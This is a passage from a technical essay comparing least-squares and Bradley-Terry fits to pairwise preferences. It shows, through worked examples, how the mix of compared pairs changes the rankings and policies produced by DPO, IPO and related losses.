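For A, B and C with equally common pairs and probability targets, the total of 0.1725 is the sum of 0.1317 and a cyclic part of 0.0408, so the cyclic part is 24% of the total. With log-odds targets it is 26%.

Jiang and colleagues compare consistent preferences to a currency market without arbitrage. A trader who changes pounds into dollars, dollars into yen and yen back into pounds should end with the amount she started with. The logarithms of the three exchange rates then sum to zero, which is the condition Bradley-Terry imposes on the log-odds around a cycle of three comparisons.

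They also split the cyclic part into inconsistency around triangles and inconsistency around longer loops that contain no inconsistent triangle. They suggest that if most of the inconsistency lies in triangles, the coarse order may be sound even though the fine order is not. For example, people might disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and about how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The longer-loop kind of inconsistency can occur only when some pairs were never compared.

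Jiang and colleagues treat the size of the residual as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking and associate a large residual with intransitive preferences. However, nearly a quarter of the total for A, B and C is cyclic, although the majority preferences among them are transitive.

### Average win rates under independent sampling

Under independent sampling the pair (y, y′) has weight μ(y)μ(y′). The factor μ(y) appears on both sides of the normal equation for y, and dividing by it leaves

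s(y) − Σ μ(y′) · s(y′) = Σ μ(y′) · [ p(y beats y′) − ½ ] = w(y) − ½,

where w(y) is the average win rate. The sum on the far left is the same for every response, so

s(y) = w(y) + constant.

The probability version thus returns the average win rate, whether or not any true scores exist. In the example, B's score exceeds A's by 0.067, which is the gap between their win rates of 61.7% and 55.0%. In this sense, Jiang and colleagues describe their method as generalising the Borda count to incomplete data.

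Under independent sampling, the logistic fit also ranks responses by average win rate, so the two methods give the same order but space the responses differently. Suppose four responses have true Bradley-Terry scores of A = 6, B = 5, D = 3 and C = 0. The table shows the probability version's scores for two sets of pairs, with C set to zero.

| Response | True score | All six pairs, equally common | Only A-C, C-D and D-B |
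|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| B | 5 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| D | 3 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fitting all six pairs gives the right order, but the gaps between scores are 0.13, 0.26 and 0.27, while the true gaps are 1, 2 and 3. A win rate cannot fall below zero, so the responses near the bottom get scores that are close together.

The spacing matters when a developer uses the scores as rewards. Let β be the weight on the penalty for departing from the reference policy. If β is set separately for each set of scores so that the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A against B by 2.7, that policy multiplies the odds of D against C by 20 under the true scores but by 7 under the least-squares scores. Changing β scales all the gaps by the same factor, so it can't correct their proportions.

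The same derivation applies to the log-odds version. Under independent sampling, the fitted score of y is its average log-odds against a response drawn from μ, again up to a constant.

### The order of A and B under other mixes of pairs

In the A, B, C example, the probability version ties A and B when A-B pairs are three times as common as each of the other pairs. The logistic fit ties them at the same ratio, because the link function has no effect when A and B have equal scores, which makes the equations for the two methods coincide. With three responses, the two methods agree on the order under every mix of pairs that connects them, so they can disagree only when there are at least four responses.

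The log-odds version switches later, when A-B pairs are 4.46 times as common. If A and B have equal shares of μ, C's share is then about 0.10, compared with 0.14 for the other two methods. The switch comes later because log-odds stretch strong preferences, which gives B's success against C more weight. The 90% preference for B over C is four times as far from 50% as the 60% preference for A over C on the probability scale, but 5.4 times as far in log-odds.

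Stronger preferences widen this difference. If B beat C 99% of the time, the probability version and the logistic fit would switch winners at a ratio of 3.9, and the log-odds version at 10.4. Between those ratios, fitting log-odds instead of probabilities to the same data would change the winner.

The result also depends on squaring the errors. Jiang and colleagues also consider minimising absolute errors, which reduces the influence of outliers. In this example, that method puts the whole error on the least common pair. A therefore leads as soon as A-B pairs are more common than each of the other two, so the switching ratio is 1.

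### A reversal when Bradley-Terry holds

It is tempting to see least squares as a way of avoiding distributional assumptions, since its equations mention no logistic curve. But score differences can match the probability targets exactly only if

p(y beats y′) = ½ + s(y) − s(y′).

Jiang and colleagues note that statisticians call this the linear model. It restricts the possible win rates. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the model implies that A beats C 110% of the time. If 100 responses are equally spaced on its scale, none can beat its neighbour more than 50.5% of the time. Under independent sampling, the scores are average win rates whether or not the model holds, so assuming linearity doesn't distort the order of the responses. Under other sampling designs, it can reverse the order even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right.

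In the example in the last column of the table, annotators compare only A with C, C with D and D with B. The true scores are still 6, 5, 3 and 0, and the logistic function converts them into preference probabilities.

- A beats C with probability σ(6) = 99.8%, a target of 0.498.
- D beats C with probability σ(3) = 95.3%, a target of 0.453.
- B beats D with probability σ(2) = 88.1%, a target of 0.381.

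The pairs form a chain with no loops, so the probability version matches all three targets exactly. It puts A 0.498 above C and B 0.453 + 0.381 = 0.833 above C, after rounding, so it ranks B above A by about 0.34. If annotators compared A with B, A would win 73% of the time, but the fitted scores imply that B would win 84% of the time. They also imply that B would beat C with a probability of 133%, which is impossible.

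This happens because probabilities saturate, while score differences do not. A's lead over C is a single step of 6, which can contribute at most 0.5. B's smaller lead consists of a step of 3 and a step of 2, each of which contributes nearly as much as A's single step. The logistic fit and the log-odds version both add 3 and 2 to get 5, compare that with 6, and correctly find that A's lead is larger.

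Collecting more judgments on these three pairs or changing their relative frequencies will not correct the order, because the fit already matches all three exactly. Adding new pairs can correct it. If annotators also compare A with B, the probability version ranks A first again once that pair is about 0.48 times as common as each of the other pairs. Comparison shift therefore affects this estimator, unlike the logistic fit, even when true scores exist and every design connects the responses.

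The extra pair also shows a weakness of the residual as a diagnostic. The four pairs now form a loop. The annotators' preferences are perfectly consistent with scores, and the log-odds around the loop add up to zero, but the probability targets add up to 0.57. The residual here comes from the wrong link function, but Jiang and colleagues' method would attribute it to a long cyclic inconsistency because the loop contains no triangle.

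### When each method finds the right ranking

Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014), in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, study when several algorithms converge to an optimal ranking as comparisons accumulate. They prove that least squares, in its HodgeRank form, converges when the preferences satisfy Bradley-Terry. The algebra suggests this result for log-odds targets, because they are then exact score differences. The four-response case shows that least squares with probability targets can fail to converge to an optimal ranking on some connected sets of pairs, even under Bradley-Terry.

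They also prove that a version of the Borda count and a maximum-likelihood Bradley-Terry fit both converge under a "low-noise" condition that is strictly weaker than Bradley-Terry. They call the maximum-likelihood result more surprising because that algorithm assumes Bradley-Terry. The equality of win rates helps explain it. When all pairs are equally common, both methods rank responses by average win rate, so they agree with the majority on every pair if the majority's choice always has the higher average win rate.

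Log-odds least squares needs the corresponding property of average log-odds, which can fail even when the property holds for average win rates. In the A, B, C example with A-B pairs four times as common as either other pair, A has the higher average win rate but B has the higher average log-odds. The logistic fit then ranks A first, as the majority does, but log-odds least squares does not. Under strong stochastic transitivity, at least with independent sampling, the two fits no longer conflict because the property holds for both averages.

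Duchi and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion because they let pairs have unequal weights. They measure a ranking by the total weight of the judgments it contradicts. The favoured response in a pair has a surplus over the other, equal to the weight of the judgments for it minus the weight of those against it. Their own low-noise condition requires that if A has a surplus over B and B has one over C, then A's surplus over C is at least the sum of the two. They prove that even under this condition, methods that sum a convex loss of the score difference over individual judgments cannot guarantee the best order.

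The theorem covers the logistic loss and also the probability version, because regressing individual labels of ½ and −½ on score differences gives the same scores as regressing their averages. The A, B, C example is an instance when A-C pairs are five times as common as each of the other two pairs. In units of one A-B pair, the surpluses are then 0.10 for A over B, 0.80 for B over C and 1.00 for A over C. These satisfy the condition, yet both methods put B above A.

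Duchi and colleagues address this by combining the judgments on each pair before fitting. Their loss subtracts the minority's weight from the majority's and penalises only a ranking that contradicts the majority. If the average preferences contain no cycle, this recovers their order for a broad class of convex losses. With A, B and C, it gives the order A, B, C whatever the mix, as long as annotators compare all three pairs. The squared loss is not in this class because it also penalises score gaps that are too large. The logistic loss is in the class, but its scores grow without limit because the minority's judgments no longer offset the majority's, so only the order of the scores is usable.

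This method is attractive under comparison shift, but it requires enough judgments to identify the majority in every pair. With one judgment per pair, there is no minority to subtract, and the combined loss is the same as the original. Duchi and colleagues show that when the average preferences contain cycles, finding the order with the least total disagreement is NP-hard, which means that an efficient algorithm for it probably doesn't exist. We therefore shouldn't expect any loss that can be minimised efficiently to find that order in every case.

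These results assume that the pairs were chosen without regard to the outcome. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso, 2017) considers judges who each have a full ranking in mind, when the data include only the items at two positions in that ranking, such as the top two. One of its examples has three items with strengths of 14, 5 and 1, where strength is the exponential of a score. If the data contain only each judge's top two, the first item beats the second in 71% of their recorded comparisons instead of 74%, and the second beats the third in 56% instead of 83%.

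The recorded frequencies fit a model of this kind exactly, with different scores, although the paper states that they no longer fit one. The recorded odds are 5 to 2 for the first item over the second and 19 to 15 for the second over the third, and their product, 19 to 6, is the recorded odds of the first over the third. The log-odds version would therefore leave no residual, but it would put the gap between the second and third items at 0.24 when the true gap is 1.61. The items stay in the correct order, and by the same algebra this holds for any number of items when the data record the top two.

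For other positions, Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues prove that this selection never reverses a majority if the judges' rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to full rankings. Counting how many opponents each item beats therefore converges to the right order, as does minimising the number of contradicted judgments, because both methods depend on majorities. They leave open whether least squares, Borda and Bradley-Terry fits also converge to the right order, although all three did well in their simulations. Bradley-Terry was slightly ahead when the rankings followed Plackett-Luce and clearly worse when they came from another model.

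All these convergence results also assume that every response can have its own score, but a neural network ties the scores of similar responses together. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, construct a worst case in which all the data concern two responses so alike that every network in the class gives them nearly the same score. A network that scores everything at zero then has almost the lowest achievable loss but fails to order the pair correctly. They conclude that for such networks a low loss does not guarantee a low ranking error, and the same is true for a squared loss.

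### Log-odds from few judgments

With unlimited judgments per pair, the log-odds version has the stronger guarantee under Bradley-Terry, but with few judgments its targets are unstable. If B beats C 90% of the time and ten annotators compare them, there is a 35% chance that all ten choose B, which makes the observed log-odds infinite. Even without unanimity, the variance of the observed log-odds is roughly 1 / (n · p(1 − p)) for n judgments, so it is largest for the strongest preferences. HodgeRank's weights depend on n but not on p, so the noisiest targets get the same weight per judgment as the most precise ones.

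One option is to drop unanimous pairs, as Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues do. This discards the clearest judgments and biases what remains. In the example with ten annotators, B wins 85% of the time on average in the remaining samples, instead of 90%. Dropping pairs can also break the chain of comparisons that connects the responses. Their formula marks missing pairs with a zero, so as written it also discards evenly split pairs, whose log-odds are zero.

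Duchi and colleagues instead describe adding a small constant, k, to both frequencies before taking the logarithm of their ratio:

log[ (p̂ + k) / (1 − p̂ + k) ],

where p̂ is the observed win rate of the first response. The result is always finite, but if k stays fixed, the targets remain biased however many judgments arrive. The bias can be enough to bring back the reversal. In the case with only A-C, C-D and D-B pairs, k = 0.01 puts B above A by 0.36 even with unlimited data. The constant has to shrink as the number of judgments per pair grows.

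With a single judgment per pair, p̂ is 0 or 1, and every target is plus or minus log((1 + k) / k). The average target over many such judgments is (2p − 1) · log((1 + k) / k), a fixed multiple of p − ½. The log-odds version is then a rescaled probability version, with the same saturation problem. Many preference datasets for language models contain only one judgment per pair, so taking logarithms does not help there. The logistic loss works with single judgments because it is linear in the label. Averaging it over them gives the same loss as using the true preference probability, without estimating any pair's log-odds.

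## Direct losses on a policy that can take any form

DPO and IPO fit scores implicitly, through the policy's log-probabilities, rather than in a separate step. If the policy can give any probability to any response, DPO ends at the policy that RLHF would reach with the logistic fit as its reward, and IPO ends at the one RLHF would reach with the least-squares fit to preference probabilities. Each loss therefore depends on the mix of pairs in the same way as the corresponding fit. A real network only approximates this flexibility. The equivalence also requires a reference policy that gives every response some probability, and comparisons that link all the responses.

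Both losses use the *log-ratio gap*, which measures how far training has changed the odds between two responses:

h(y, y′) = log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′) / π_ref(y′)).

A gap of zero means the odds of y against y′ are the same as in the reference policy, and a gap of 0.69 means training has doubled them.

### DPO as a logistic fit

DPO puts the implicit reward, β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), into the logistic loss as the score of y. Two responses' implicit rewards differ by β · h(y, y′), so the loss on a record with winner y_w and loser y_l is

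−log σ(β · h(y_w, y_l)).

Computing it takes four log-probabilities, one for each response under each of the two policies.

The mean loss over many judgments of one pair is H(p) + KL(p ‖ σ(βh)), the same expression as for a Bradley-Terry fit. Every policy defines a set of scores through its implicit rewards, and any set of scores s comes from the policy proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(s(y) / β). Searching over policies is therefore the same as searching over scores. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum whether or not Bradley-Terry holds, as long as the logistic loss has a minimiser.

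A gradient step on each record pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down, with a weight proportional to the probability that the implicit rewards give to the wrong outcome. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, conclude that a response becomes more likely when it wins more often in the data than the current policy implies, and less likely when it wins less often. If each response has its own logit (its log-probability before normalisation), this is strictly true of the logit but not always of the probability, which also depends on how the other logits change.

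### IPO as a least-squares fit

Azar and colleagues derived IPO from a different objective. They maximise the policy's average win rate against responses drawn from μ, minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference policy, so τ plays the part of β. The reward is now w(y), the average win rate of y, and the same closed form gives the optimal gap:

h(y, y′) = (w(y) − w(y′)) / τ.

A squared loss could pull the gap towards this value, but the data contain labels, not win rates. Azar and colleagues therefore replace w(y) − w(y′) with a label I that is 1 if y won and 0 if it lost. This is the wrong target for a single pair, because the average of I is p(y beats y′), not w(y) − w(y′). But when y and y′ are sampled independently, the discrepancies cancel over all pairs, because h is a term for y minus the same term for y′, and the two losses then differ only by a constant.

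Each record can be read in both directions, as a win for y_w with label 1 and as a loss for y_l with label 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives, up to a constant,

( h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ) )².

This is the IPO loss. On a pair where y wins a share p of the judgments, its mean is

p · (h − 1/(2τ))² + (1 − p) · (h + 1/(2τ))² = ( h − (p − ½)/τ )² + p(1 − p)/τ².

Only the first term on the right depends on the policy. If the gaps can fit every pair at once, the minimiser sets each gap to (p − ½)/τ. Otherwise, it fits the gaps to these values by least squares, weighting each pair by its frequency. In both cases, the scores τ log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) are exactly those of the probability version of least squares.

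This last calculation does not assume independent sampling, so it describes IPO under any mix of pairs. Under independent sampling, the fitted scores are average win rates, and IPO finds the policy that Azar and colleagues wanted. Under other designs, IPO can rank a worse response above a better one, as least squares did when the true scores were A = 6, B = 5, D = 3 and C = 0 and the only comparisons were A-C, C-D and D-B. In that example, with a uniform reference policy, DPO with β = 1 gives A 70% and B 26%, but IPO with τ = 0.25 gives A 17% and B 66%.

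### Policies for A, B and C

In the three-response example, A beats B 55% of the time, A beats C 60% and B beats C 90%. The table gives the policy that minimises each loss when the reference policy is uniform, with β = 1 for DPO and τ = 0.25 for IPO.

| Pairs in the data | Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally common | DPO | 36.7% | 49.2% | 14.1% |
| All three equally common | IPO | 36.7% | 47.9% | 15.4% |
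| A-B 4.5 times as common | DPO | 44.2% | 41.5% | 14.3% |
| A-B 4.5 times as common | IPO | 43.5% | 41.0% | 15.5% |
| No A-B pairs | DPO | 13.0% | 78.3% | 8.7% |
| No A-B pairs | IPO | 20.0% | 66.5% | 13.4% |

Changing the mix of pairs affects these policies much more than changing the loss. With either loss, the policy favours B when the pairs are equally common and A when A-B pairs are 4.5 times as common. The switch happens at a ratio of 3, where A and B tie in the underlying fits.

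The policies are similar partly because τ is a quarter of β. When p is near ½, its log-odds are about 4(p − ½), so DPO's target for a pair, the log-odds divided by β, is close to IPO's target when τ = β/4. If τ equals β instead, IPO stays about four times closer to the reference policy than DPO does on nearly evenly matched pairs. The two targets differ more as preferences get stronger, so the policies differ most in the last two rows, where nothing offsets B's 90% record against C.

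Azar and colleagues also describe both methods with one general objective, which maximises the average of some increasing function of the preference probability, minus the KL penalty. The identity function gives IPO. The log-odds function gives RLHF and DPO if Bradley-Terry holds. When Bradley-Terry fails, the log-odds objective scores each response by its average log-odds, the same quantity that the log-odds version of least squares recovers under independent sampling. In the example with equal shares, the resulting policy gives 34% to A, 54% to B and 12% to C, which differs from the DPO policy.

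### Unanimous preferences

The original argument for IPO concerned preferences on which everyone agrees. Suppose B always beats C, and annotators compare only A with C and B with C. DPO can match the A-C preference with a finite gap, log(1.5) / β. But on B-C pairs, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimiser. Whatever the value of β, B's probability tends to 100% and the probabilities of A and C fall towards zero, even though a majority would prefer A to B.

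Under IPO, the B-C gap stops growing at 0.5/τ. With τ = 0.25 the gap is 2, and the policy gives A 15%, B 75% and C 10%. With τ = 1 the gap is 0.5, and the policy gives them 29%, 44% and 27%. So a developer can still use τ to control how far the policy moves from the reference. This control is weaker along chains of comparisons. If each of ten responses always beats the next and annotators compare only neighbours, the gap between the first and last responses is 4.5/τ.

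A single unanimous pair does not by itself make DPO diverge. If annotators also compare A with B, and all three pairs are equally common, DPO with β = 1 gives A 35%, B 55% and C 11%. C sometimes beats A, and A sometimes beats B, so raising B's score without limit would eventually increase the loss. DPO diverges only when the logistic fit has no finite solution, which requires a group of responses that has never lost to the others. This happens easily in practice, for example when a prompt has only two responses and one judgment. Its only pair is then unanimous, and a free policy diverges on it.

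β still matters before training converges. With β = 10, multiplying the odds of B against C by ten reduces the loss on those pairs to about one ten-billionth, so a developer who stops early would never see the odds change that much. Azar and colleagues acknowledge early stopping as a remedy. They also explain why RLHF might be less affected, even though an exact logistic fit would give it infinite rewards too. In practice, developers regularise reward models, which makes them underfit and keeps the rewards finite. DPO lacks that protection because it has no separate reward model.

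Their experiments used small invented problems. In one, the data held three judgments: the first response beat the second and the third, and the second beat the third. DPO put nearly all its probability on the first response at every regularisation strength they tried, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when regularisation was strong. (At τ = 1, IPO's minimiser gives 45%, 32% and 23%.)

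Another experiment, which is harder to interpret, has four responses, of which the fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1 IPO chose the fourth response and DPO the first, and they attribute DPO's result to the 99% preference. But choosing the first response cannot minimise DPO's loss if all pairs are equally common, because the logistic fit then ranks responses by average win rate, which is 69% for the fourth and 50% for the first. The 99% preference alone therefore cannot explain the reported result, though an uneven mix of pairs or incomplete training could.

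### Other convex losses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, place DPO and IPO in a wider family of losses. They treat each comparison as a classification problem, predicting which response won, and apply a loss f to the scaled gap u = βh(y_w, y_l). The logistic loss gives DPO, the squared loss gives IPO (with β = 2τ), and the hinge loss, used in support vector machines, gives the preference part of SLiC. They show that any member of the family has the same optimum as RLHF with a reward model fitted by the same f.

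The choice of f determines the policy's target gap on a pair. Minimising p · f(u) + (1 − p) · f(−u) gives the following targets.

| Loss | f(u) | p = 55% | p = 90% | p = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−u)) | 0.20 | 2.20 | infinite |
| Squared | (u − 1)² | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − u) | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |
| Exponential | e^(−u) | 0.10 | 1.10 | infinite |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − u)² | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1 or more |
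| Savage | 1 / (1 + e^u)² | 0.20 | 2.20 | infinite |

The last column depends on the tail of f, meaning its behaviour at large u. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses keep falling, so unanimous judgments push the gap up for ever. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses reach zero at u = 1 and then give no further push, and the squared loss pushes back. Tang and colleagues make this argument about tails and conclude that the right β depends on f. (They present the family as convex, but the Savage loss is bounded and so cannot be.)

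The hinge loss has the same target for a 55% majority as for a 90% one, so it does not reflect how strong a preference is. In the A, B, C example with a uniform reference policy, it gives A and B equal probability whenever A-B pairs are less than four times as common as each of the other pairs, including when there are no A-B pairs. It is less sensitive to the mix of pairs over that range only because it does not rank either of A and B above the other.

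Tang and colleagues require f to slope downwards at zero. For a convex f, this ensures that the majority's choice gets a positive target gap. The guarantee applies to a pair that the model can fit independently of the others. When no policy can fit every pair, the optimum can still put one in the wrong order, as DPO and IPO both do with A and B when the pairs are equally common.

Tang and colleagues found experimentally that the variants gave similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference policy, although the best β differed considerably between variants. The variants also performed similarly on a summarisation task once β was tuned. This suggests that much of the apparent difference between two losses can come from comparing them at the same β.

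### The ratio of chosen to rejected responses

Pan and colleagues describe the DPO optimum in terms of the data alone. Let π_w be the distribution of winning responses in the dataset and π_l the distribution of losing ones. Their theorem is that DPO's minimiser is proportional to

π_ref(y) · ( π_w(y) / π_l(y) )^(1/β).

The formula relies on winners and losers being independent given the prompt, which they assume just before the theorem. That assumption already implies Bradley-Terry, with log(π_w(y) / π_l(y)) as the score, although they say that the formula does not rely on Bradley-Terry. The formula is then the usual RLHF optimum with this score as the reward.

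The formula can fail without independence. Suppose a prompt has two responses, annotators always compare them, and y wins 80% of the time. The reference policy is uniform and β = 1. The ratio π_w / π_l is 4 for y and 1/4 for the other response, so the formula gives odds of 16 to 1 in favor of y. DPO fits the preference exactly and gives 4 to 1. In the A, B, C example with equally common pairs, the formula gives 36%, 55% and 9%, compared with DPO's 37%, 49% and 14%. The formula ranks these responses correctly because a higher ratio goes with a higher win rate when every response faces the same mix of opponents. The formula suits data in which one source supplies the winners and another the losers, but not ordinary annotation, where the label decides which response is the winner.

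Pan and colleagues infer that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. When β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the formula reduces to π_w, so DPO reproduces the chosen distribution. But they note that β is commonly between 0.03 and 0.1, and the exponent 1/β then has a large effect. If the reference policy is split 50-50 between two responses and the chosen distribution is 60-40, DPO with β = 0.1 gives the better response 98% probability. An unrestricted policy can therefore produce much better responses on average than the chosen ones, though it cannot produce a response that the reference policy never gives.

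Their experiments nevertheless support the practical advice to improve the chosen responses. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of responses from five quality tiers, as rated by a reward model, and tested it with AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares its answers with a baseline's. On UltraFeedback prompts, with the rejected response always from the worst tier, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5% when the chosen response came from the best tier instead of the low tier. With the chosen response always from the best tier, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% as the rejected tier varied.

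They also study training in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy generates the rejected ones. When β is small, every record has a weight close to one half. The push against the rejected responses then averages to nearly zero, because the policy's probabilities must sum to one, so it cannot make all its own samples less likely at once. This makes the training mostly ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. In their tests, the two methods scored 37.6% and 35.8% on UltraFeedback, and 19.0% and 18.7% on the Open Assistant 2 dataset.

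### A proposed condition for equivalence with RLHF

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods agree only when the reference policy is good enough. They assume that Bradley-Terry holds with true reward r* and require, for every pair in which people prefer y_w to y_l,

log π_ref(y_w) − log π_ref(y_l) > −(r*(y_w) − r*(y_l)) / β.

In other words, the RLHF optimum must give the preferred response the higher probability. They claim that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if this condition holds. They say that when it fails, DPO keeps increasing the preferred response's advantage over the reference policy, while RLHF stops at its own optimum.

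A case with two responses contradicts the "only if" part. Suppose people prefer y 80% of the time, but the reference policy gives it a probability of 1%. With β = 1, RLHF multiplies the odds of y by 4, raising its probability to 3.9%. The condition fails because the optimal policy still favours the other response. DPO's mean loss is −0.8 log σ(h) − 0.2 log σ(−h), which is smallest at h = log 4, so DPO also gives y a probability of 3.9%.

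The proof reaches a different conclusion because it includes only the records in which y won. Raising y's probability above the RLHF optimum lowers the loss on those records but raises it on the 20% of records in which y lost, and at the optimum the two effects balance. If no one ever preferred the other response, DPO would diverge under any reference policy, and so would a reward model fitted to the same data. With unlimited data and a free policy, whether DPO diverges depends on whether the logistic fit exists, which the reference policy does not affect.

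Yang and colleagues are right that a policy with a low DPO loss may still give the losing response a higher probability than the winning one. DPO rewards a change relative to the reference policy, and when the reference favours the losing response, the change may be too small to reverse that order. They acknowledge that RLHF can also produce such a policy, because it keeps the policy close to the reference.

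They report that the condition failed for 45.5% of the pairs in a dataset, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference policy and β = 0.1. The reference log-probability differences had a standard deviation of 46.7, and the mean correction from the reward was 0.20. That correction corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02, or a preference of only 50.5%, so the reward they used was probably not on the log-odds scale. Typical corrections could be much larger than they estimate: a 90% preference would give a correction of 22, though that is still less than half the standard deviation.

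Their alternative, Constrained Preference Optimization, adds a margin that the preferred response must exceed. They tested it with poor reference policies, which they made by fine-tuning the model on rejected responses. From these starting points, their method reached length-adjusted win rates of 24% to 28% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15% to 17% for DPO. The margin seems to help when the reference policy is poor. The experiments do not test the equivalence claim, because Yang and colleagues did not train an RLHF model for comparison.

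### DPO loss and win rate

A policy's win rate is the probability that its response beats one from a chosen opponent. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove that a measure based on preference data alone must be a win rate to respect both the preferences and how often each response occurs. This win rate may apply an increasing function to each preference probability. They also show that a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate, even if training keeps drawing new responses from the current policy.

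For example, suppose X and Y are equally good, each beats Z two thirds of the time, and Bradley-Terry holds. The reference policy is uniform and also serves as the opponent, and β = 1. The table compares two policies, described by their probabilities for X, Y and Z.

| Measure | 80%, 10%, 10% | 49.95%, 49.95%, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| DPO loss, all pairs equally common | 0.89 | 1.61 |
| DPO loss, policy's responses against the reference's | 0.87 | 1.15 |
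| Win rate against the reference policy | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| KL divergence from the reference policy | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The first policy has the lower loss on both kinds of data, but it wins less often and is further from the reference policy. The second policy almost never produces Z, which under the logistic loss amounts to a confident prediction that Z never wins. Its loss is high because Z wins a third of its comparisons with X and Y. This error hardly affects the win rate, because the policy produces Z so rarely.

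This result concerns using the loss as a guide during training. Zhang and Ranganath note that direct methods often share their optimum with an objective that maximises a form of win rate, subject to a penalty. Under independent sampling, IPO shares such an optimum by design, and as β shrinks towards zero, DPO concentrates on the response with the highest average win rate, if there is only one. Before training reaches the optimum, however, the checkpoint with the lowest DPO loss may not be the one that wins most often, so Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate.

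They also tested methods that optimise win rates directly, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model and two public datasets. They varied the function applied to the preference probabilities, including the identity, as in IPO's objective, and the log-odds, as in RLHF's. No choice was consistently best. On one dataset, win rates against the starting model ranged from 44% to 67% across settings, and even training with the exact preference probabilities did not reliably help. Success at minimising the training loss predicted the win rate better than any of these choices did. For a real network, the population optimum may therefore be less informative about the trained policy than how close the optimiser gets to that optimum.

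## Direct losses on a policy of limited form

A response of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10^500 forms. A network with eight billion parameters cannot set the probability of each one separately, so it can express only some sets of implicit rewards. If the true scores lie outside that range, DPO is misspecified even when the judgments follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and its result again depends on which pairs annotators compare. RLHF avoids this if its separate reward model can express the true scores, but DPO has the advantage when the reward model is weaker than the policy network.

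### DPO as a projection onto expressible rewards

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, assume that judgments follow Bradley-Terry with a true reward r*. They prove that DPO projects r* onto the rewards that some policy in the class can express, minimising the same weighted divergence as the logistic fit. Each pair's weight is the number of times annotators compared it. The fit again depends on the mix of pairs, this time because the policy cannot express the scores that reproduce the preferences, whereas with A, B and C no such scores existed.

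If the policy class can express r*, DPO reaches the RLHF optimum regardless of how often each pair appears in the data. Otherwise, DPO gives up accuracy on rare pairs to fit the common ones more closely.

### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. Response 2 beats response 1 in 73% of comparisons and response 3 in 88%, and response 1 beats response 3 in 73%. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so each response starts with a probability of one third.

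Up to a common constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0. The true rewards put responses 1 and 2 both above response 3, but this policy can raise one of them relative to response 3 only by lowering the other. An exact fit to the 1-3 pairs requires βθ = 1, while the 1-2 pairs require −0.5 and the 2-3 pairs require −2. No single value fits all three, so the value DPO reaches depends on the pair frequencies.

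Suppose 1-3 pairs are k times as common as each of the other pairs. At θ = 0, the slope of the loss has the opposite sign to

k · (0.731 − 0.5) − 2 · (0.731 − 0.5) − (0.881 − 0.5) = 0.231k − 0.843.

The factor of 2 appears because the implicit rewards of responses 1 and 2 differ by 2βθ. The loss is convex in θ, so DPO raises θ, and with it the probability of the wrong response, whenever k exceeds 3.65. The table gives the results for β = 1.

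| Frequency of 1-3 pairs relative to each other pair | θ | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | −0.43 | 20.5% | 48.1% | 31.4% | 1.17 |
| 3.65 times | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 |
| 10 times | 0.40 | 47.2% | 21.2% | 31.6% | 0.90 |
| Only 1-3 pairs | 1 | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% | 0.85 |

At a ratio of 10, the best response becomes the least likely, and the expected reward falls below that of the untrained policy. Gopalan and colleagues tested this case with 50 comparisons of responses 1 and 3 and five of each of the other pairs, and their results match the table. The calculation assumes unlimited judgments and exact optimisation, so neither more data nor a better optimiser would help.

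Lowering β makes the problem worse in one respect, because the fitted value of βθ stays at 0.40 and θ therefore grows. At β = 0.1, the policy gives response 1 a probability of 98%.

IPO reverses the order at the same ratio of 3.65. Its expected reward fell only to 0.97 in the experiment, but that run used τ = 1, a much stronger penalty than DPO's β = 1. At the comparable setting of τ = 0.25, IPO's expected reward also falls to 0.90, so the smaller drop is not evidence that IPO is more robust.

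DPO can also lower the expected reward when all pairs are equally common. Suppose the reference policy has θ = 2, which gives the three responses probabilities of 87%, 2% and 12%. With β = 1, DPO again changes θ by −0.43. Response 2 gains a little, but most of the probability that leaves response 1 goes to response 3, and the expected reward falls from 0.90 to 0.87. RLHF with the true rewards would increase θ and raise the expected reward to 0.94.

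### The approximation for large β

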